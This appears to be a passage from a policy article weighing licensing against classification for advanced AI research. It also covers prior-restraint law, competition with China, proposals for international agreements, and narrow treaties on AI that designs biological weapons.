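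The legal standard for classification would be much harder to meet. Enforcing classification would be a classic prior restraint, which the government can justify only by showing that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1971 the government failed to meet this standard when it tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher argued in 2025 that AI's destructive power had not been demonstrated the way the atomic bomb's had. The hacking incidents of 2026 provide some evidence of harm, but they don't show that publishing a particular research paper would cause a catastrophe.

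Classification would also affect far more people than licensing, which covers a small number of organisations with thousands of chips. A secrecy rule could cover any university researcher with an idea. Prosecutors sometimes avoid trials over leaks because the evidence could reveal more secrets. Secrecy could also stop safety researchers from checking one another's work. Licensing training is more practical, though it would do less to slow the spread of methods.

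### China and other foreign developers

ITIF argues that restricting American companies would give China a strategic advantage without removing the risk. Koonin calls regulation that slows only Western developers "strategic abdication". He expects countries to break any agreement that becomes burdensome, citing the wide gap between promises and results in climate treaties. A government bound by an AI agreement would also fear losing military power. Developers could move abroad, too.

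Sanders replies that the United States and China can negotiate. The Los Angeles Times article quotes him comparing the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. Sanders and Casar would make it American policy to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

The comparison shows that rivals can agree to limit a dangerous technology. But inspectors could count missiles, while nobody can yet reliably verify AI training between hostile states. The reply therefore depends on institutions and equipment that do not exist. It also leaves open what the United States should do while negotiations continue.

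Foreign competition is a weaker objection to some licence conditions than to others. Better security would help preserve an American lead, because stealing a finished model is much cheaper than training one. American companies might lose some biology customers if they had to filter training data, but filtering would have little effect on their models' programming skill. Long delays and refusals would damage that lead most, especially if Chinese developers were only months behind.

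Other countries might adopt similar rules. Carpenter and Ezell note that European drug regulation was once weaker than American regulation but moved towards it, despite fears that countries would compete to have the loosest rules. But drug companies had a strong reason to accept the stricter standard, since they wanted to sell in the United States, whereas a foreign government that wants AI for its own armed forces does not need American customers.

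Koonin considers a comprehensive treaty futile but supports narrow agreements, for example on AI systems that design biological or chemical weapons. These systems have few legitimate uses, so a government that bans them gives up little. Other countries would probably find it easier to adopt a matching licence condition on biological weapons than a general limit on training.
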